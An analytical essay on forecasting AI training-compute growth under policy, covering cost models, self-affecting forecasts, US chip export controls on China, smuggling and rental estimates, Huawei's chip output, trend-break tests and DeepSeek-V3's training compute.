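A fixed ceiling on chip quality still lets the developer buy chips, but only the same ones at the same price every year. B continues to grow, so K grows 2.25× a year instead of 5×. After one year the developer has less than half the compute it would have had, and after five years it has about one fifty-fourth.

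That is a much larger loss than the trend figures alone would imply. In the model, spending growth also slows, from 3.5× to 2.25× a year, because a dollar spent on compute brings the developer less. Spending grew partly in response to falling prices, so its growth rate changes when policy does. If an analyst removed only the 1.49× from the growth rate and left spending growth at 3.5× a year, the gap after five years would be about sevenfold.

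The size of both effects depends heavily on a. In each row of the table, growth without the policy is 5× a year.

| Value of a | Compute under a constant 25% extra cost | Equivalent delay | Yearly growth under a fixed chip ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% of its former level | 2.4 months | 2.8× |
| 0.5 | 64% | 3.3 months | 2.25× |
| 0.7 | 48% | 5.5 months | 1.3× |

A cost that rises every year also lowers the growth rate. If policy raised the total cost of compute by 10% each year, growth would fall from 5× to 4.1× a year with a = 0.5.

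The two effects can be hard to tell apart in the data. A drop to 64% is small compared with the uncertainty in a single estimate, since even Epoch AI's "confident" figures may be wrong by a factor of 3. If the extra cost started halfway through six years of evenly spaced models, an analyst who fitted one straight line to all of them would find growth of about 4.5× a year. By extending that line, the analyst would mistake a one-time drop for a permanent slowdown.

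Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, shows the effect a fixed ceiling can have. In early 2024 the H100 and H200 offered about three times as much performance per dollar as the H20, according to Epoch AI. By the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia's newer GB300 offered about seven times as much as the H20, which had hardly changed. Epoch AI assumed that the H20's price stayed constant, so any discounts on it would make the true gap smaller.

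The model leaves out much, including competition between developers, limits on their borrowing, and the effect of their purchases on chip prices. It also assumes the developer can adjust its compute immediately.

### Building for future rules

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and training compute growing at 5× a year increases 25-fold in that time. Developers therefore have to commit money long before they know the rules that will apply to the data centre, and its size depends on the policy they expect when it opens.

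Suppose developers see a 50% chance of a 25% charge on compute that would apply from the opening date. The expected charge is 12.5%, and in the model with a at 0.5 they build 79% of what they would have built if they expected no charge. If the government then drops the plan, they have about a fifth less capacity than they would have wanted. If it goes ahead, they have more than the 64% they would have chosen had they been certain of the charge. Either way, the policy affected construction before the government decided, and a comparison of capacity just before and just after the decision would miss that effect.

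A policy's effect also depends on how long people expect it to last, as it did for Lucas's investment tax credit. A temporary charge on buying chips can reduce purchases more in the short run than a permanent one would, because developers have a reason to wait until it ends. A temporary charge on operating data centres would hardly affect a centre due to open after the charge ends.

Construction times may also slow the trend, even if policy doesn't change. Epoch AI argued in a newsletter that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds roughly a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Renting chips for less than $30 million takes almost no time. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. An investment of $300 billion might require new chip factories, which take four to five years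 to build.

Investors are unlikely to commit such sums at once, because they don't know what the returns will be. They are more likely to pay for one expansion, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. As lead times grow, they wait longer at each stage. On this reasoning, a developer's first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than in 2030 as the trend implies.

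The argument applies to the total compute a developer owns or rents. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total was growing about 2.2× a year, but thought developers could keep increasing training compute 5× a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training. That share would have to grow about 2.3× a year, from a tenth to about half in two years, so this can't go on much longer.

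Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect on lead times could be half as large as it estimated. Developers can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. More recent figures show little sign of the predicted slowdown. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in compute spending at 3× a year for OpenAI and 4× for Anthropic, which was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter.

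Lead times depend partly on governments. US federal environmental reviews averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, and faster permits would let data centres and power plants open sooner. If a government restricted compute in 2027 and growth then slowed, the cause might be the restriction, longer lead times or the limit on run length.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts can influence the decisions behind the growth rate. A forecast of rapid growth may lead a government to restrict compute, or a developer to buy more chips to keep up with its rivals. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the activity it was meant to predict.

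Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, disagreed, as did Herbert Simon in the same year. They distinguished private forecasts, which affect nothing, from public ones, which people act on. Let R(f) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the forecast f. The forecast is correct if:

f = R(f)

Suppose that compute would grow 6× a year if nobody published a forecast, and that governments react to forecasts by adding restrictions, so that a forecast of f leads to actual growth of R(f) = 6 − 0.2f. A forecast of 6× would then be wrong, because growth would be 4.8×, but a forecast of 5× would be correct.

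Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that such a forecast always exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a drawing. On a square with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

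Finding the forecast is harder, because the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast (Palacio-Vera 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). In more complex settings, a correct forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even otherwise well-behaved economies can lack a correct forecast unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

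Policy can also break the continuity condition. Suppose a government will impose a cap if the published forecast exceeds 5× a year, and growth will be 3× with the cap and 6× without it. A forecast of 5× or less leads to 6× growth, and a higher forecast leads to 3× growth, so no single-number forecast can be correct.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster who chooses at random between forecasts can be right on average even when R jumps. In this example, the forecaster could publish 5 two-thirds of the time and a number just above 5 the rest of the time. Average growth would then be 5, matching the average forecast, although each forecast would be wrong by 1 or 2. Perdomo also proved that forecasts can pass strict tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. His method learns from many repeated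 outcomes. This seriously limits its use for compute policy, because a government may impose a cap only once.

Forecasters more often refit their models as new data arrive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for machine-learning models whose predictions affect the data they are later trained on, repeated refitting converges if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. The continuous example behaves the same way. After publishing 6 and seeing 4.8, the forecaster publishes 4.8 and sees 5.04, then publishes 5.04 and sees 4.99. Each error is a fifth of the one before. If growth fell by more than one point for each point added to the forecast, the errors would get larger.

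Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast "performatively stable" when refitting on the data that follow it leaves it unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because those data give no reason to change the forecast but don't show what would have happened after a different one. A compute trend that keeps holding could be stable in this sense without being policy-invariant.

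This is most likely among people who try to do what they expect others to do, whom Palacio-Vera calls "trackers". If every developer expands at the rate it expects of its rivals, a credible forecast of 3× a year would come true, and so would one of 5×. A policy that changed what developers expected of one another could then change growth considerably even if it added little to their costs.

Moore's law is the best-documented example of a technology forecast that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) describes the law as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism" through the 1980s. Chip companies kept to the timetable because they expected their competitors to, even though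 a slower pace might have been more profitable if everyone had adopted it.

In the 1990s the industry deliberately changed the timetable. American chip companies and their suppliers began publishing roadmaps that set out which technologies they would need and when. The 1994 roadmap scheduled a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years. The next generation came a year early, and the 1997 roadmap set a two-year interval for the one after it. Flamm calculated that the shorter interval could increase the annual fall in cost per component from 30% to 41%. He doubted that anyone could determine how much of the acceleration the roadmap caused, because competition from Korean and Taiwanese producers was also increasing. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) puts more weight on deliberate effort. Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment, so Moore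 and his associates promoted Moore's law and helped establish the roadmaps to set the industry's pace.

Moore's law has also been less accurate than its reputation suggests. In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) argues that the law appears to have held for decades because people kept revising it as the industry changed. Analysts can make the same mistake with compute trends if they refit the line and then describe the trend as unbroken.

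Qureshi (2024), in *Compounding Intelligence*, describes Moore's law as an "aspirational goal" for the chip industry and expects AI to keep improving in a similar way. The parallel is imperfect because AI developers don't publish a joint roadmap. Qureshi also concludes that attempts to curb AI development would be futile because the underlying trends toward faster chips and better open-source models would continue anyway. But a trend that depends on companies pursuing a goal can change if policy gives them a reason to pursue a different one. Faster and cheaper chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and most of the rest depends on how much developers are willing to spend.

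## How chip buyers and sellers responded to export controls

The controls on chip sales to China have a longer record than any other compute policy, so they offer the best evidence of how people adjust to such policies. Since October 2022, Chinese companies and their suppliers have found several ways to keep adding computing power, and the US government has repeatedly changed the rules in response.

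### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, issued the first controls on chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits on chips from 17 November 2023, extended them to more countries, and applied them to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and on more chipmaking equipment.

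US export policy both tightened and loosened in 2025. In January, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration began requiring licences in April for the H20, the chip that Nvidia then sold in China, and announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It lifted the H20 restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

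The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls further on 15 January 2026. Officials now review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. An independent American laboratory must test it, and shipments of each product to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers.

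The rule defines eligible chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The ceiling is 21,000, and an H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the latest rule, which concerns data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, when the rule appeared in the Federal Register, exporters have needed a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. This threshold is the capacity of about 760 H100s. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying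 US-headquartered company. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Two days earlier, Nvidia had told investors that it had stopped shipping China its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) put Nvidia's third-quarter sales of those chips in China at $2.4 billion.

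### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the AI chips available to Chinese companies from every source, roughly as of the end of 2025. The figures are in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges.

| Source | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
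| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague's independent estimate, based on the needs of Chinese AI models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring, although ChinaTalk expects its figure to be right only to within a factor of ten.

Foreign chips that China bought before the first controls account for only about 63,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of the total. That share would have shrunk anyway, because chips have improved and demand has grown sharply since 2022. But almost all the data on Chinese purchases up to October 2022 covered a kind of transaction that the rules were about to end.

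### Redesigned chips

The 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia could comply by getting under just one limit, so it made the A800 and H800, which had roughly the arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100 but slower connections.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the second rule stopped the sales. Together these amounted to 155,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half times as much as China had bought legally in the two years before controls. Much of the increase probably came from the global rush for AI chips in 2023 and from the H800's higher speed, but the first limits evidently did little to hold purchases back.

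The October 2023 limits on arithmetic performance were much stricter. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance but unusually high memory bandwidth. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them by April 2025, for almost $18 billion. Those chips amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference (running a finished model for users), which depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

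Along with a similar AMD chip, these redesigned products make up about 86% of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate of legal foreign purchases. A 2022 forecast that the rule would end China's legal supply of advanced chips would have been far too low for 2023, while one that ignored the controls would have overestimated training capacity after 2023 and missed the shift towards inference. Counting in H100-equivalents hides that shift because the unit measures only arithmetic.

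### Smuggling

Chinese buyers paid more for processing power when they bought H20s than when they bought smuggled chips. They spent $18 billion on H20s for 224,000 H100-equivalents, or about $80,000 each. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking the H20. Epoch AI converts that to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $23,000 each. This comparison overstates the advantage of smuggled chips, since H20 buyers were also paying for memory bandwidth and ChinaTalk doubts that Nvidia would service large clusters of smuggled chips. But the price gap helps explain why a black market grew after the October 2023 rule.

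Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much computing power had been smuggled into China. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists alleged had been diverted there, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It lowered this figure because some allegations might be false, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of the total. Second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely volume per seller, and allowed for chips that bypass these sellers. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents with the first method and 700,000 with the second.

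The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, which would be about a third of China's compute, excluding chips rented abroad. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because the share of smuggling that goes undetected is so uncertain. Epoch AI put it between 10% and 80%. ChinaTalk's lower estimate is also fragile, since one new criminal case raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

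Trade statistics can be used to check for smuggling without guessing how much of it is detected. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Mismatches in trade data can have causes other than smuggling, so the gap is better evidence that large-scale smuggling occurred than it is for any particular total.

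Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing power tripled from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. Computing power grew faster than the number of chips because smugglers had moved on to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The fixed performance limit on legal chips didn't apply to this part of China's supply, so its quality kept rising as the best chips improved.

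The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found little chip smuggling in late 2023 but expected larger operations to follow. The new limits had just made smuggling more worthwhile, so this forecast did better than a trend line through the data available at the time, which would have predicted very little smuggling.

The controls also made China's chip purchases harder to measure. Before October 2022, company accounts and customs records covered most of the foreign chips that China bought. They now miss a large part of the supply, so a series based on them could show a sharp fall in purchases when the actual fall was much smaller.

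### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally use restricted chips, including Nvidia's best, by renting time on them in foreign data centres. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal between Tencent and a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s, or about 37,500 H100-equivalents. Much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years.

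Rental is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's table. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper end is roughly all the compute available for commercial rent after subtracting what American AI laboratories use, so it is a ceiling on what Chinese companies could be renting. King believes the actual amount is near the lower end, if press reports are accurate.

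Sources also disagree about whether rented chips can be used for large-scale training. ChinaTalk argues that communication delays between China and foreign data centres probably rule it out, but Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Training requires fast communication among the chips inside a cluster, but the engineers who start and supervise it can be far away.

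A forecaster who tracks chips by country would attribute this growth to Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan. Epoch AI's import data imply that about 10% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Because that figure measures where the hardware is, it can stay low while Chinese companies quickly gain access to more compute, which the controls are meant to limit.

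### Stockpiling

Stockpiling depends on when buyers expect a rule to take effect. After the 2022 controls, companies complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security that it had given them too little time to prepare. The bureau, which had timed the rule with the expected response in mind, replied that a six-month delay would have allowed Chinese buyers to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile components for supercomputers.

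Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has the best-measured stockpile. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the company stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign memory and partly finished chips in 2024 and 2025. A teardown of its main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also supplies Nvidia, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

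Huawei used much of this stock in 2025. Epoch AI expects the remaining Samsung memory, plus memory smuggled in 2025, to be enough for about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026. At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.77 H100-equivalents per chip, these chips would provide about 330,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of Huawei's expected output for the year.

Stockpiling breaks the usual link between purchases and production. Memory imports rise before an expected ban, which can look like a lasting increase in demand, and factories keep producing chips after imports fall. Huawei's production is expected to nearly double, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, but a forecast that extends that growth would rely on stockpiled memory that Huawei can use only once.

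### Chinese-made chips

Those 1.5 million Huawei chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total computing power would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates.

Huawei has had to design its chips around what its suppliers can make. The processors in the 910C each measured about 665 square millimetres. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut this to about 400, probably because larger ones fail too often at SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer it now mostly relies on. One version of the 950 also appears to use slower memory, because Chinese factories couldn't yet make enough of the high-bandwidth kind.

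As a result, Huawei's progress reversed when measured in H100-equivalents. The Ascend 910B counts as about a third of an H100 and the 910C as about three-quarters, but the 950 counts as only half. The measure somewhat understates the 950's performance because it leaves out the speed the chip gains from a lower-precision number format. Even so, extrapolating from the 910B and 910C would have given a next chip faster than an H100.

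Extrapolating from a short series can also mislead for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company statements to estimate that its capacity rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. If capacity kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would reach about 500,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI projects 141,000, because one building was nearly ready in August and the images showed only one other under construction.

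Horinger, a showpiece Chinese data centre, already draws 170 megawatts, but it has just 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI believes Horinger runs on 910B and 910C chips, so it probably contains foreign memory and processors.

### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

Critics argue that export controls have helped create the Chinese chip industry they were meant to restrain. Soon after the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first rule, a member of Congress forwarded it a similar warning from a constituent, who said that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that China's chip development has followed the tightening of US controls, and notes that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them.

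Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Orders for Huawei's 950 chip were growing while regulatory uncertainty held up shipments of Nvidia's H200.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that the controls should stay because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. The manufacturing evidence strongly supports his claim about Huawei for this decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain about that far behind through 2030 without the lithography machines that US controls keep out of China.

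Memory is currently the tighter limit. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can provide in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3× to 9×. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia's overall lead over a Huawei restricted to Chinese memory, which would shrink only from about 200× to 100×. The trend in Chinese memory production alone would suggest a much faster recovery. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as China produced for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

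The two sides are partly describing different policies. Restrictions on AI chip sales push customers from Nvidia to Huawei, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment limit what Huawei can make for them. Huawei's revenue and share of the Chinese market can therefore rise quickly even as China falls further behind in total computing power. Treating "export controls" as one variable combines these opposing effects.

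It is harder to tell how much of Huawei's growth the chip limits caused. Huawei was developing Ascend chips before 2022, and the United States had already restricted sales to the company in 2019. The Chinese government also has its own reasons to want a domestic chip industry and has pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports, so trade did not return to its earlier pattern. Chinese officials may have been responding to the prospect of future controls as much as to the rules then in force.

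Chinese companies seem less committed to self-reliance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in one quarter of 2026 is consistent with that prediction. Some of the demand that has moved to Huawei would probably move back if both governments allowed it.

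### Rules that react to workarounds

Lucas modeled policy as depending on the state of the economy, and chip controls have depended on it too. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the 2022 limits, and the 2023 limits covered the redesigned chips. Nvidia then made the H20, which Washington restricted 18 months later. The January 2026 rule offers a more lenient review only to chips already on sale in the United States, so a new chip designed for China would not qualify.

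The same happened with overseas computing. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it became unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences. Quartz (2026) reported doubts about whether companies operating in places such as Malaysia had used this uncertainty to obtain Blackwell chips. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to these subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The November rule then restricted rental. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick singled out the five additional countries because they posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

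US export policy has also responded to bargaining with Beijing. In 2025 the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by restricted Chinese companies, China imposed broad restrictions on rare-earth exports, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* cites a statement by Lutnick that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart shipments of rare earths and magnets. This bargaining makes policy harder for companies to predict than if Washington simply closed any workaround that became large, in which case they could learn to use each one heavily while it lasted.

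Control over the rules has shifted within the US government too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Normally the bureau writes such rules and then asks those bodies for comments, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A company trying to predict the next change would have to guess which department will be in charge and what the two governments will be negotiating about. Lucas thought economists could not forecast responses to policy made this way.

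None of the main versions of the controls has lasted much more than a year. Scharre's estimate that older chips would raise training costs tenfold by 2027 held the technical limits fixed. That assumption helps show what the limits do, but it poorly predicts the rules companies will face. A forecast of Chinese compute must also assume how Washington will respond if Chinese companies find a new source of chips, and how Beijing will respond in turn.

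The November rule already gives data-centre operators a reason to keep their Chinese customers below the equivalent of 760 H100s, because they then don't need a licence. The threshold covers linked data centres as well as single sites, which makes it harder to split a large customer among several buildings. But Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from data centres inside the United States. Chip sales to those data centres are not exports, so they don't need export licences.

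## Whether China's compute and capability trends changed

Redesigned, smuggled and rented chips kept Chinese developers supplied after 2022, but perhaps with less compute than they would have had without US export controls. If so, their largest training runs should have grown more slowly. Epoch AI found a slowdown in data from early 2025, but it began a year before the controls.

### The break test

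Epoch AI split a 7 January 2025 snapshot of its model database into Chinese and other models, counting a model as Chinese if at least one of the organisations behind it had its headquarters in China. After dropping models without a date or a compute figure, it had 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others. It kept those that ranked among the ten largest in their own group when they were released, and then only the language and multimodal models released since 2018. That left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

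For each group, Epoch AI compared a single straight line on a logarithmic scale with two lines that either met at a break or had a gap there. It tried a break in every month that left at least ten AI models on each side. It chose between the fits mainly by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that favours a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. When two fits scored almost equally, it chose the one that better predicted AI models left out of the fitting. If those predictions were also about equally good, it chose the simpler fit. It then repeated the procedure on 1,000 resampled datasets to get 90% intervals for the lines.

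The results depend somewhat on these choices:

| Method | Chinese models | Other models | Gap widens each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's preferred fit | Break in October 2021, then 2.9× a year | No break, 4.8× a year | 1.7× |
| Lowest criterion score only | Upward jump in April 2021, then 3.5× a year | Break in December 2019, then 4.3× a year | 1.2× |
| Largest model at each date, since late 2021 | 3.1× a year | 4.2× a year | 1.4× |

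On the preferred fit, Chinese developers at the start of 2025 needed about two more years of growth to match the level others had already reached. At 2.9× a year, that is a gap of about 8×.

### A slowdown before the controls

Both break dates come well before October 2022, and any effect of the controls should have been delayed beyond that date because Chinese developers could keep using the chips they already had and could legally buy the H800 until November 2023. A slowdown caused by the controls would most likely appear in models released in 2023 or 2024.

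The end of catch-up growth could explain why the Chinese trend bent, but not why the gap widened. Chinese developers started later on large language models and could scale up quickly by following OpenAI's example. By the end of 2021, Huawei, Inspur and Baidu had each announced a model with at least 200 billion parameters, more than GPT-3 had. If they had simply finished catching up, the Chinese line would have bent at about this time and then run parallel to the other one.

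Earlier American restrictions might have contributed. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, which should mainly have hurt developers that trained on Huawei's chips. Few developers did, as Epoch AI found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 used Western hardware. In 2018, the United States also began pressing the Netherlands not to sell SMIC the most advanced lithography machines. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would otherwise have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. But SMIC would have received its first machine only in 2019, probably too late to affect training runs in 2021.

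Anticipation of the controls explains the timing less well than it first seems to. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Chinese companies stockpiled chips whenever they expected new restrictions. Stockpiling gives developers more compute before a ban, so it should have sped up growth in 2021. Anticipation could have slowed growth only if investors had foreseen the controls a year ahead and refused to fund large clusters.

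Missing data could explain some of the slowdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses a separate database of computing clusters, recorded fewer new Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022 and suggests that owners may have become more secretive to avoid American scrutiny. But the database consistently covered 10% to 20% of China's total computing performance, and a constant undercount lowers a trend line without changing its slope. To explain the whole difference between 2.9× and 4.8×, the largest Chinese models of early 2025 would have to be about five times as large as recorded. An error that big is possible for a few closed models, but not for models whose developers publish their size and training data.

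The date of the break is also uncertain. Changing the selection rule moves it by six months, and a gradual slowdown has no single date. If the real change came in 2023, adding newer models should move the estimated date closer to that year.

The test could also have missed an effect of the controls because it allowed at most one break. Suppose Chinese training compute grew 4.8× a year from October 2021 to the end of 2022, then 2.1× a year for the next two years. Total growth would be the same as at a steady 2.9× a year, so the test could fit a single bend in 2021 and miss the later slowdown. Epoch AI also rejected fits with a downward jump as implausible at the frontier, so it couldn't have found the one-time drop that a constant extra cost would cause. Much of that drop would be missing from its sample anyway, because the sample leaves out any model smaller than ten earlier ones.

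A steady growth rate after October 2022 would not show that the controls had failed. ChatGPT came out the following month and set off a worldwide boom in AI spending, which might have sped up Chinese growth if the controls had not partly offset it. A slowdown in 2023 would not prove that the controls had worked either, since a shortage of Chinese investment could also have caused it.

Epoch AI returned to the subject in April 2026 with *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which does not repeat the test but reports that the gap in training compute has grown, "though not dramatically so". Its author guesses that the gap in companies' total compute has hardly changed.

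Epoch AI's estimates for individual Chinese models in 2025 show very different amounts of growth in training compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released 10 months later, took 4.2 × 10²⁴, only about a quarter more. But Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max took perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁵, more than four times as much as DeepSeek-V3. The Qwen3-Max estimate is speculative, and a new test for a break in the trend would depend heavily on a few such estimates.

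### Why scarcity might encourage efficiency

The controls are meant to limit what Chinese AI can do. That depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with a tenth of its rival's training compute could match the rival's effective compute by being ten times as efficient.

People often assume that scarcity makes efficiency more valuable, but this isn't always true. Suppose, as before, that the value of compute to a developer rises with the power a, and add algorithmic efficiency A:

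value = B × (A × K)^a

Efficiency improvements are worth more to developers with more compute. A 10% improvement in A raises the value by the same percentage whatever K is. But when a is 0.5, a developer with a tenth of the compute has only 32% of the value, so it gains only 32% as much.

Chips are often a safer investment than research, but a developer that can't buy more chips has more reason to spend its next dollar on research. AI Frontiers quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Chip scarcity can also raise the absolute return on research if customers only want models close to the frontier, because the same improvement might keep a small developer in business but only save a large one some money.

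### DeepSeek's training runs

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 is the most detailed public account of training under the controls. The company used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure became famous, but it excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek noted in the report.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the network into parts and sends each token through a few of them. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, the standard formula gives:

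6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing this by the chip-hours shows that the H800s ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is typical for a large run. DeepSeek saved compute mainly by doing less arithmetic per token, and it sped up much of that arithmetic by using 8-bit numbers.

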